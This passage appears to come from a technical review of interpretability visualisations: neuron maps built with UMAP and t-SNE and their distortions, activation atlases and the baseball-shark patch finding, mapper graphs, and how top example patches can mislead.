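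$$V_i\leftarrow(1,0)+0.01\,[\,0.5\,(0,1)-0.731\,(1,-1)\,]\approx(0.993,\;0.012)$$

$$V_j\leftarrow(0,1)+0.01\,[\,0.5\,(1,0)-0.269\,(1,-1)\,]\approx(0.002,\;1.003)$$

The dot product of dog face and furry body rises from 0 to 0.015, the dot product of dog face and car falls from 1 to 0.98, and *J* falls from 2.32 to 2.30. These changes are tiny, but training goes through the pairs 30 times.

Suppose two neurons appear *a* times as a pair and *b* times as a random match. If nothing else affected their vectors, *J* would be lowest when their dot product was log(*a*/*b*). The embedding therefore captures how much more often two neurons appear as a pair than as a random match, but only roughly, because each vector must also fit thousands of other neurons.

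Some of the random neurons will be related. If 20 of the 512 neurons in a layer respond to dogs, ten random draws for one of them have about a 32% chance of including at least one other. Park and colleagues mention that too many random neurons could add noise.

The paper also reports that more rounds of training usually produce more distinct clusters, and that the settings were chosen because the results looked good. The gaps between clusters on the map therefore depend partly on when training stopped. The paper doesn't give the length of the embeddings or the settings for the flattening step, which can matter just as much.

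### What t-SNE and UMAP do

Park and colleagues use UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. Like the older t-SNE, UMAP prioritises keeping near neighbours together over matching every distance. De Bodt and colleagues compare both algorithms to a physical system in which all points repel each other, neighbours also attract each other, and the points move until the forces balance.

t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. For points *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* in the original space,

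$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

which is high for near neighbours and almost zero for everything else. (This *σ<sub>i</sub>* is a width and has nothing to do with the function *σ* above.) Averaging the two directions and rescaling gives one value *p<sub>ij</sub>* per pair. For the positions *y* on the map, t-SNE computes a similar set of values,

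$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

and moves the points to minimise the mismatch Σ *p<sub>ij</sub>* log(*p<sub>ij</sub>*/*q<sub>ij</sub>*). Each pair counts in proportion to *p<sub>ij</sub>*, so separating two near neighbours is costly. For two points that were far apart to begin with, it hardly matters whether they end up five centimetres apart or fifteen.

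UMAP starts with a graph that links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. It gives a link of length *d* the weight exp(−(*d* − *ρ<sub>i</sub>*)/*σ<sub>i</sub>*), where *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1, even if it is far away. UMAP then lays out the graph, using stronger attraction than t-SNE does. According to de Bodt and colleagues, this stronger attraction is the main difference between the two methods and the reason UMAP's clusters look tighter.

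In both algorithms, the most important setting is the number of neighbours, which t-SNE calls perplexity. The map brings out small groups when this number is low and broader structure when it is high, so the number should fit the size of the groups one hopes to see. If five neurons respond to watermarks and the number is 50, each has links to at least 46 neurons that don't, and the five may not appear as a separate group. UMAP also has a minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly points can pack together.

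Both algorithms improve a layout step by step and can get stuck in different final layouts depending on the starting positions. Implementations often start from a simpler map to keep some of the broad structure. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) lists two methods for making this map: principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, and Laplacian eigenmaps, which use the graph of neighbours.

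### Topographic activation maps

Krug and colleagues compared eleven of the many other ways to place neurons for their topographic activation maps, which they modelled on pictures of brain activity seen from above the head. Each neuron in a layer has a fixed place, and its colour shows whether it is more or less active than usual for one class. A single layout therefore gives one picture per class.

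Six of the eleven layouts use one method each:

- a self-organising map, which assigns neurons to the cells of a grid
- a graph of the 7.5% most similar pairs, drawn with an algorithm that pulls linked neurons together
- PCA
- t-SNE
- UMAP
- particle swarm optimisation, which treats neurons as particles that attract similar ones and also spread out evenly

The other five start with one of the first five methods and then use the particle swarm only to space the neurons evenly.

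Krug and colleagues tested the layouts on small networks for MNIST digits, beginning with a layer of 128 neurons. They judged the pictures by eye and kept only the methods with even spacing. With t-SNE alone, for example, the colouring filled the gaps between neurons and enlarged a red region, making it look as if most neurons were highly active. They then ran each remaining method 100 times. UMAP followed by even spacing scored best overall and was clearly best on the convolutional network, though t-SNE with even spacing came close on the simpler network. A particle swarm that started from random positions did badly on both.

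These scores measure how good the pictures look. One is how much a picture changes when it is blurred or shrunk, and the others are the number and size of its coloured regions. A layout with large, smooth regions scores well, and such regions form only if neurons with similar activity are close together. But Krug and colleagues did not check whether each neuron kept its nearest neighbours. The neurons are also spaced evenly to remove gaps, so their density on these maps has no meaning.

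Krug and colleagues planted labelling errors, and the maps helped reveal them. In the test set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts as trousers. The network still recognised most of these as T-shirts, which counted as mistakes. The map for the misclassified "trousers" looked much like the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which suggested that the labels were wrong. In another test, they trained a network on MNIST after relabelling 90% of the 0s as 1s. The maps for correctly and wrongly classified 0s looked nearly the same. Sneakers and ankle boots in the clothing data gave the same pattern simply because the network confused them, so this pattern is a less specific sign of wrong labels.

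Krug and colleagues also looked for racial bias in VGG16, a widely used image classifier, with a balanced set of face photographs. The maps for seven racial categories were easier to tell apart than the maps for seven random groups of faces, though the "Latino-Hispanic" map could be mistaken for a random one. They treat the result as a reason to test later applications for particular biases, not as proof that these applications are biased. That caution is right, since the maps came from an early layer, where differences in average skin colour or lighting could alone produce different maps.

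Finally, they followed a network through 1,875 batches of training on MNIST. Shapes appeared on the maps after about 20 batches, became more detailed after about 120, and changed little after 500. The maps for the digits 1 and 4 settled earlier than those for 0 and 6. For this comparison, they computed the layout once, from the trained network, and used it for every stage. A new layout for each stage would have moved the neurons, and nobody could have distinguished these moves from real changes in activity.

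### Distances, sizes and gaps on the map

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP map means little, because both algorithms scale distances separately for each point. A neuron whose neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets the same weights as one whose neighbours are at 10, 20 and 30. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, demonstrates this with three artificial clusters of different spread. All three are roughly the same size on the t-SNE map. A tight cluster of neurons that respond to dogs and a loose cluster that responds to textures could therefore look equally compact.

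The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. In one example, the map shows two obvious clusters although all the points in the original data are nearly the same distance apart. The paper also shows that moving a single data point can break up the clusters.

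Points that belong between two groups are especially hard to place. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people and note that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a map might place neuron 55 of mixed4e among the cat neurons, with no sign that it also responds to cars.

The distance between two clusters is just as unreliable. De Bodt and colleagues warn that it doesn't indicate how far apart the clusters are in the original data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of published uses, found that researchers commonly read it that way. Park and colleagues infer from the remote position of the watermark neurons on their map that these neurons rarely activate with others. This is plausible, but the top images are better evidence for it than the distance.

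Researchers have measured these distortions. De Bodt and colleagues applied six methods to four datasets (Wikipedia paragraphs, two collections of cells, and human genomes). t-SNE was best at keeping each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS were best at keeping the overall pattern of distances. *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) found the same trade-off on five datasets. UMAP and t-SNE were far better than any form of MDS at preserving neighbours, but poor at preserving global structure. This contradicts Park and colleagues' description of UMAP as preserving both. *N2D* (2019), a paper on clustering, similarly claimed that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE does.

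Switching to MDS would not solve the problem for a map like NeuroCartography's. Rauber and colleagues preferred MDS for their neurons because it gave more coherent groups, but they measured correlations within a single layer. When neurons are compared by their top images instead, most pairs are equally dissimilar because they share no images. De Bodt and colleagues found that MDS produces a shapeless cloud when most distances are about the same, as happened with the Wikipedia paragraphs. Most of the useful information is in the few pairs that do overlap, and UMAP and t-SNE are designed to preserve that information.

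### How to check a map

The most direct check is to count how many true neighbours are still neighbours on the map. For each of *N* neurons, find the *k* nearest neurons in the original data, *A<sub>i</sub>*, and the *k* nearest on the map, *B<sub>i</sub>*. The fraction preserved is

$$Q_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

De Bodt and colleagues use *k* = 10, so a dog-face neuron scores 0.6 if six of its ten nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest on the map. The four missing neighbours are replaced by four neurons that were not among the original ten. Placing InceptionV1's 6,960 neurons at random would give an average score of about 0.0014, so even a low score can be far better than chance.

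A perfect score may be impossible because, in a plane, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. If a general dog neuron is the closest match for 30 neurons that each respond to one breed, at least 24 of those 30 must have a different nearest neighbour on the map. As de Bodt and colleagues point out, the best score a dataset allows is usually unknown, so the score is more useful for comparing maps than for deciding whether one is good enough.

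The average score can also hide bad regions, since a map may be reliable for dog neurons and useless for texture neurons. Colouring each neuron by its own score makes these regions visible.

Comparing NeuroCartography's map with the embeddings tests only UMAP, while comparing it with the number of top images that neurons share tests the whole process, including the random pairing and the training. Users need the second comparison because two neurons that share no images can still have similar embeddings. It should leave out neurons that share images with fewer than ten others, since they don't have ten true neighbours to preserve.

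The same formula can measure how much a map depends on chance. One can make the map twice with different random seeds and let *A<sub>i</sub>* and *B<sub>i</sub>* be a neuron's neighbours on the two maps. For NeuroCartography, the second run should repeat the shuffling and training as well as UMAP. Neighbours that appear in only one run are not worth interpreting. Changing the number of neighbours in UMAP similarly tests how much the map depends on settings. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a map is right, because the same algorithm can make the same mistake every time.

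Shuffling the second neurons among the pairs in *D* tests whether the method creates clusters by itself. The shuffle keeps each neuron in as many pairs as before but destroys the relationships between neurons. If a map made from the shuffled pairs still shows distinct clusters, similar clusters on the real map are only weak evidence that their neurons are related.

A group that passes these tests still needs to be checked against the activations. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on two-dimensional positions, because the resulting clusters would reflect the map's distortions too. If a dozen neurons form an island on the map, it is better to compare how many top images they share with each other and with neurons outside the island.

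## What does a map of activation patterns show that a map of neurons does not?

A map of neurons gives each neuron a single point, which can't show both the cats and the car fronts that excite neuron 55 of mixed4e. A map of activation vectors largely avoids this problem because each point reflects the activity of a whole layer. The other neurons that cat faces and car fronts excite are mostly different, so their points should be far apart.

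Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI introduced the activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, where they compare combinations of neurons to words. The 512 neurons of mixed4c make 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three, but most of these combinations probably never matter in the network. An atlas shows only combinations that real photographs produce.

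### How to make an activation atlas

Carter and colleagues ran a million random ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP. They then laid a grid over the points, averaged the original vectors in each cell, and made a synthetic image for each average. The size of each image can show how many vectors its cell contains.

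To make a synthetic image, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the network's activations closer to a target. Let *v* be the average vector of a cell and *h* the activation vector that the synthetic image produces. The usual method maximises the dot product *h* · *v*. Carter and colleagues maximise

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}=(h\cdot v)\,(\cos\theta)^n$$

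where *θ* is the angle between *h* and *v*, and a larger *n* makes the angle more important.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for fur and one for grass, and the target is pure fur, *v* = (1, 0). An image with some fur and even more grass gives *h* = (3, 4), while an image with a little less fur and no grass gives *h* = (2, 0). The dot products are 3 and 2, so the usual method ranks the grassy image higher. With *n* = 1, the scores become 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the image with only fur ranks higher.

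Each cell also gets a label, the class it supports most. For an activation vector *h* and a class *c*, the estimated support is

$$h\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c=\sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c}{\partial h_k}$$

where logit<sub>*c*</sub> is the network's score for the class. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the score rises with it, then adds up the results. The cell's support for a class is the average over its vectors.

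In mixed5b, this calculation is exact apart from a constant, because after that layer the network only averages the activations and multiplies them by fixed weights. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and Carter and colleagues warn that the top labels there can be fairly arbitrary. The labels are also easy to misread. Some cells labeled "hippopotamus" show only water, because water is evidence for a hippopotamus.

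### What the atlas of InceptionV1 showed

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads fill the top-left corner. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and finally water. Other regions show text, buildings, plants, and fruit arranged mostly by colour.

The map also has a large region showing people, although very few ImageNet classes label people. Its cells support classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", things that people hold or wear. The skin colour in these images is uniform, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

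Some properties change gradually across the atlas. One path through the fruit region seems to follow the number of fruits in view, and another runs from individual people to crowds. Carter and colleagues traced these paths on the flattened map and don't know whether they are smooth in the original space.

Atlases of successive layers show categories separating. Mixed4a has a vague region for mammals, while mixed4b separates animals from people. The cells that support "cabbage" show nothing very specific in mixed3b, leaves of some kind in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b.

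Other things appear separately in one layer and together in a later one. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in different cells, both of which support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell shows both. Carter and colleagues interpret this as the network combining two old concepts into a new one.

That may be right, but two simpler explanations are possible. A position in mixed5b covers much more of the photograph than one in mixed4c, so it may include both the beach and the sea. Averaging could also create the mixture. If half the vectors in a cell have a sand neuron at 8 and a water neuron at 0, and the other half have the reverse, their average is (4, 4), the same as if both neurons had an activation of 4 in every vector. The synthetic image would show sand and water in either case. Looking at the individual vectors in the cell would show whether averaging caused the mixture.

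The class "fireboat" is a clearer example of combination. In mixed4d, the cells that support it show windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so windows alone can't identify a fireboat. The water in the background helps tell the two apart.

### Baseballs and sharks

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes. They kept only the vectors that strongly support at least one of the two, and placed each vector further left or right according to which class it supports more. They set the vertical positions with t-SNE, so that similar vectors were at similar heights.

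The shark side of the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark" included an odd image that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The class it supported most was "baseball". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using the same detector for baseball stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the label to "baseball".

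Carter and colleagues found similar cases in other comparisons. A round, shiny, metallic feature distinguished "scuba diver" from "snorkel", although it mainly supported "steam locomotive". They think the network uses its steam-locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles distinguished "wok" from "frying pan", presumably because more of the training photographs of woks contained noodles.

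They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one about two times in five, and about one time in two when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working only by covering part of the object. According to OpenAI, the noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, and some of the other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

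These results are good evidence that people can use an atlas to find real weaknesses in a network. The prediction that adding a baseball to an image of a whale would make the network label it a shark came from looking at the atlas, and would be hard to guess otherwise. The experiment also changes the input and measures the effect, which is much stronger evidence than a synthetic image that looks like two things at once.

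However, the success rates are for patches that people had picked as promising, tested on one network with photographs from its training data. They don't measure how often an odd image in an atlas leads to a working patch. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons reveal nothing of the kind and that a systematic search would probably find more effective patches.

The experiment also does not establish the mechanism. Noise is a weak control, because any recognisable object might make the network less likely to recognise the whale. Pasting in an apple or a tennis ball would be a better test, and a baseball without stitching would show whether the stitching matters. The atlas cell is an average, so baseballs and shark mouths could activate different neurons and still share a cell. Comparing the activation vectors for real baseballs and shark mouths would check this.

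A co-activation map would probably have missed the connection between baseballs and sharks. Hardly any photograph contains both, so neurons that respond to one are unlikely to share top images with neurons that respond to the other. Even if a single neuron responds to both, its 200 top images could easily all show baseballs.

### Which neurons are responsible?

The baseball image illustrates Park and colleagues' objection to such maps, which is that they don't show which neurons to inspect or switch off. Some of this information can be recovered, because the average vector behind each cell has one entry per neuron. An atlas could usefully subtract the layer's overall average from this vector, to remove neurons that are active nearly everywhere, and list the neurons with the highest remaining entries. These neurons would only be candidates, because an average doesn't show whether they were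 active at the same time, as in the example of sand and water.

Carter and colleagues describe a related weakness of their atlas. It shows each combination of neurons as a single picture without showing the parts, so it doesn't help readers imagine new combinations, such as "water" added to "windows". It also can't show most connections between distant regions. For example, a cat cell and a car cell may both depend on neuron 55, but the atlas doesn't link them.

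An atlas is therefore better for finding unexpected things that a layer represents, while a map of neurons is more useful for working out how the network computes them. Finding the baseball mistake did not require knowing about individual neurons, but repairing it inside the network probably would.

### Samples, grids and comparisons

An atlas can only show what is in its sample. A million photographs contain 196 million positions in mixed4c, so a sample of a million vectors covers only one in 196 of them. Suppose one kind of ear appears only in one class and covers five of the 196 positions in a typical photograph. With about 1,000 photographs per class, the sample would contain around 25 vectors for that ear. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but a sample of that size would contain only two or three for the ear, and these would be lost in the average of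 some larger group.

The choice of photographs matters for the same reason. Carter and colleagues used the training set because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognise. An atlas made from other photographs would show which of those things appear in them. The researchers suggest using atlases this way to summarise an unfamiliar collection of images.

A coarser grid averages more vectors into each cell, just as wider bars in a histogram group more values together. If a million vectors were spread evenly over a 10 by 10 grid, each cell would average 10,000 of them, and small groups would be lost in the averages. A 100 by 100 grid would leave 100 per cell but produce 10,000 images to look through. Carter and colleagues partly solve this by switching to a finer grid as the user zooms in. They also tried grouping the original vectors with clustering algorithms such as k-means,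 which would avoid averaging vectors that only look close on the flattened map, but they subjectively judged the resulting images harder to interpret.

Atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different models, are also hard to compare because each atlas has its own layout, so similar features appear in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to using atlases to improve models. A partial remedy would be to sample the same photographs for both atlases and highlight where the vectors from a chosen group of photographs fall in each.

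### TopoAct's branches and loops

An atlas averages vectors that are close on the flattened map, even if they were far apart in the original space. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by grouping the vectors before drawing anything. It shows the result as a mapper graph, a network of linked clusters that summarises the shape of the data.

They took one randomly chosen activation vector from each of 300,000 ImageNet photographs and sorted the vectors by length, which is large when the neurons are strongly active overall. They divided the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals and clustered the vectors within each. Because the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to two clusters, and the graph links any two clusters that share a vector.

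For example, suppose the points form a ring and are grouped into three overlapping intervals by their distance from the bottom of the ring. The nearest interval contains one cluster at the bottom, the middle one contains two (the left and right sides), and the farthest contains one at the top. Linking the clusters that share points gives a loop of four clusters, so the graph preserves the shape of the ring.

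In mixed4c, Rathore and colleagues found a cluster of 381 vectors that split into two branches, one leading to animal legs and the other to human faces. The most common classes in the cluster were the seemingly unrelated "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", and its photographs of rugby players and elephants contained both legs and faces. The vectors from these branches were scattered across t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same data. A loop in mixed4d linked clusters for the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes.

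The method can produce some branches by itself. Activations in these layers are never negative, so two vectors of length *r* can be at most *r*√2 apart. For the leg and face graph, Rathore and colleagues treated vectors in mixed4c as neighbours if they were within 1,330 of each other. Any two vectors shorter than about 940 are therefore neighbours, whatever they represent, while longer vectors can be far enough apart not to be. A fork may then form only because weak activations are close together and stronger ones have room to separate.

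*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) found the same arrangement in ResNet-18, another image classifier. In a late layer, short vectors from many classes formed the centre of the graph, and longer vectors formed branches that each belonged to a single class. The pattern appeared both with one random position per image and with all positions, so it didn't depend on the sampling. Comparing vectors by direction instead of distance would remove the effect of length. Rathore and colleagues did this for one of their graphs of a language model, but not for the legs and faces.

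To check that the legs and faces weren't an accident, they used PCA to project about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, and the vectors from the two branches stood apart from the rest. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clustering had already selected vectors that were close together. Rebuilding the graph from different photographs would be more convincing.

The graph also depends on the number of intervals, their overlap, the distance that counts as close, and the property used for sorting. Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust these settings until they see what they hoped for. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) notes that sorting by an unsuitable property can make the graph misleading.

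Researchers have since used mapper graphs to compare models, a task for which activation atlases work poorly. *TopoAlign* (2026) presents a method for comparing two models' graphs as a whole and region by region. Most earlier tools showed one graph at a time or left users to match the clusters by hand.

### Atlases of newer models

The original atlases show a network from 2014. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Each point in these atlases represents a whole image patch, not a position within it, because Gustav and colleagues used the vector in which UNI summarises the patch. They used t-SNE for the layout and grids of 10 by 10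 or 20 by 20 cells.

Unlike Carter and colleagues, Gustav and colleagues had experts label the cells. Four pathologists looked at the synthetic images without knowing a correct answer for each. The researchers measured the pathologists' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Task | Agreement on atlas images |
|---|---|
| Nine types of colorectal tissue | 0.58 |
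| Five cancers, similar ones merged | 0.82 |
| Five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers, similar ones merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

The pathologists' agreement on real images of the nine tissue types was 0.75, so the atlas images were harder to identify but still recognisable. Labels computed from the model's class scores, much as in the original atlas, agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. This is some of the best evidence that such labels are meaningful, at least when the classes look different.

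With eleven separate cancers, agreement was close to chance. Gustav and colleagues attribute this to the tissue, since the pathologists also disagreed more about real images of these cancers. Averaging could also contribute, because a map cell that mixes two cancers gives an image typical of neither. Measuring agreement only on cells dominated by one cancer would help separate the two explanations. Gustav and colleagues also used some judgment in choosing the layer. They inspected all 24 layers for the tissue data and chose layer 14, because earlier layers separated the tissues poorly and later ones had become too specialised.

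Other recent maps of vision models plot the features learned by sparse autoencoders. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) maps 32,000 features for the vision model DINOv2. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* maps 10,240 features of an image generator and lets users paint with them. Carter and colleagues had imagined something similar in the original atlas article, where a user would dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint trees with it.

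## What do example image patches reveal and hide?

Example patches are crops from real photographs, unlike the synthetic images in an activation atlas. They show only things that occur in the data, so they are a natural place to start when inspecting a neuron. They can still mislead, because a tool can show only a handful of crops from a million photographs, and most tools pick the ones that activate the neuron most strongly.

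### From a photograph to a patch

To find a neuron's example patches, a program runs every photograph in the dataset through the network. For each one, it records the highest value in the neuron's activation map and its position. It then sorts the photographs by this value, keeps the top few and crops each one around the recorded position. The crop is usually the same size as the neuron's receptive field, so it contains every pixel that could have affected the activation.

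Suppose a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a peaks at column 10 and row 14 of the 28 by 28 grid, counting from zero. Each grid step is 8 pixels, so the centre of the crop is near pixel (84, 116). The receptive field is 59 pixels wide, so the crop runs from about pixel 55 to pixel 113 across and from 87 to 145 down. The crop covers 7% of the photograph, so it could show a dog's nose but leave out the lawn behind it.

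Keeping only one peak per photograph avoids repetition. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a each cover 59 columns of pixels and share 51 of them, so without this rule the top nine patches could be nearly identical crops of one dog.

A program can also vary how many photographs it keeps for each neuron. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) keeps those that reach a minimum fraction of the neuron's highest activation, up to a maximum number. It found that some neurons are active on almost all images, while others respond strongly only to their few highest-ranked images. If a neuron's activation falls from 10 to 2 after five photographs, a fixed list of nine ends with four photographs that activate it only weakly. Printing the activation beside each patch would show this drop.

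### When the crop is the whole photograph

Image patches are larger for neurons in deeper layers. In mixed4a, a patch can cover 58% of the photograph. From mixed4b onwards, the receptive field is wider than the photograph, so the patch is the whole photograph. If it shows a dog, a sofa and a window, the viewer has to guess which of them activated the neuron.

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in AEVis, a tool for explaining why slightly altered images fool a classifier. In ResNet-101, a much deeper network than InceptionV1, every pixel affects the neurons from about layer 10 onwards. AEVis therefore shows discrepancy maps instead of crops. To make one, a program covers an 8 by 8 pixel square of the photograph, runs the photograph through the network again and records how much the neuron's activation changes. It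 repeats this across the photograph, then darkens everything except the squares that made a large difference. For one neuron, the maps highlighted the heads of pandas. Liu and colleagues point out that without the maps, a viewer might have concluded that the neuron detected whole pandas.

Another neuron in the same study was harder to understand. It mattered for recognising a Shetland sheepdog, but its discrepancy maps showed white stripes with black edges. The researchers loaded more sheepdog photographs before they noticed that these dogs have a white stripe between their dark eyes, where the neuron was highly active. The maps showed where to look, but the researchers still had to work out what those places had in common.

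Another solution is to stretch the neuron's activation map over the photograph as a heat overlay, which takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed the map. However, each cell is 16 pixels wide in mixed4c and 32 in mixed5b, and the overlay shows where the neuron is active, not which pixels caused the activation.

Discrepancy maps measure the effect of the pixels directly, but they require many runs of the network. Even if the squares don't overlap, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph needs 784 extra runs. With nine photographs for each of InceptionV1's 5,488 main neurons, that could mean 39 million runs, about 30 times as many as one pass through ImageNet's training set. The method can also miss features that occur twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough to excite a neuron, covering one eye changes the neuron's activation little, so both eyes may appear dark on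 the map.

### How many patches, and which ones?

CNNVis, a tool by Liu and colleagues that clusters neurons, keeps the top five patches for each neuron but shows only one at a time, and the user can switch between them. An expert who tried it found that the five patches looked much alike for neurons in lower layers, so one patch may well be enough there.

In later layers, a single patch may show only part of what a neuron responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron whose top 15 images include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The paper suggests that it may be a "something underwater" neuron, which would be hard to guess from one image of a turtle. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports a neuron that responds to both apples and sport scenes. Suppose that a fifth of the photographs that strongly activate such a neuron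 show apples, and that they are ranked randomly among the rest. There is then an 80% chance that the top patch shows no apples, and a 13% chance that none of the top nine do.

Sorting the patches by what they show makes a mixture easier to see. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* groups a neuron's images with a clustering algorithm. Krishnan and Ramanan (2016), in *Tinkering Under the Hood*, instead use PCA or t-SNE to spread many high-scoring patches over a plane, describing each patch by the inputs the neuron received from the previous layer. For a neuron in the third layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, these inputs are 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers. Two patches can produce the same activation from very different inputs, and the layout separates such patches. For one neuron it separated bird heads facing different directions, and for another it roughly separated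 keyboards, cruise ships and text.

Near-duplicates also call for judgment. If four of nine patches show the same dog, removing three makes room for more variety. But repetition can be informative, as with the watermark neurons in NeuroCartography, where the main clue is the same mark on patch after patch. Showing one copy with a count would preserve this clue and save space. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to units of a sparse autoencoder, discarding any that are active on too few distinct images.

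### A neuron for dog faces and carpets

None of these choices helps if the patches come only from the top of the ranking. In an invented example, a dataset of 100,000 photographs has 5,000 that show a dog's face, 6,000 that show a carpet, and none that show both. A neuron's highest activation is 10, and its top nine patches are all dog faces.

| Activation | Photographs | Dog faces | Carpets | Other |
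|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 60 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 to 8 | 240 | 180 | 36 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 1,200 | 240 | 780 | 180 |
| 2 to 4 | 6,000 | 300 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| below 2 | 92,500 | 4,223 | 984 | 87,293 |

Of the 7,500 photographs that activate this neuron above 2, two thirds show carpets and only a tenth show dog faces. Most dog faces hardly activate it at all. Yet anyone who saw only the top nine photographs would call it a dog-face neuron. NeuroCartography would also place it among dog neurons on its map, because about 160 of the neuron's top 200 photographs show dog faces.

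Nine patches drawn at random from the 7,500 photographs would instead include six carpets on average, and 37% of the time they would include no dog face. Taking a few patches from each range of activation works better. With three from each of the top four rows, the first row's patches would usually all be dog faces and the fourth row's would be mostly carpets. A heat overlay could then help show whether curly fur and carpet pile excite the neuron for the same reason.

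*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for labelling neurons, sampled real neurons in this way. Labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted these lower-ranked images better. The paper partly attributes this to the dataset, which has few images of each complex concept. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50,000 photographs, or 50 per class, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching photographs after the top 0.1%. The unrelated images below that point may therefore reflect very weak responses. This is another reason to sample by activation, as in the table, and not only by rank.

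### Misleading top examples

If someone removed all the dogs from the dataset, the invented neuron's top patches would mostly show carpets, and its apparent meaning would change. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found similar changes in BERT, a language model. They looked up the sentences that most activated neurons in its last layer, using four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings had nothing obvious in common.

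Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons. The annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also agreed on a pattern for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a clear pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

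The illusion comes partly from the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten are likely to have something in common even if the neuron does not detect it. Unusual sentences also recur across neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that were most distant from the others filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10%. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

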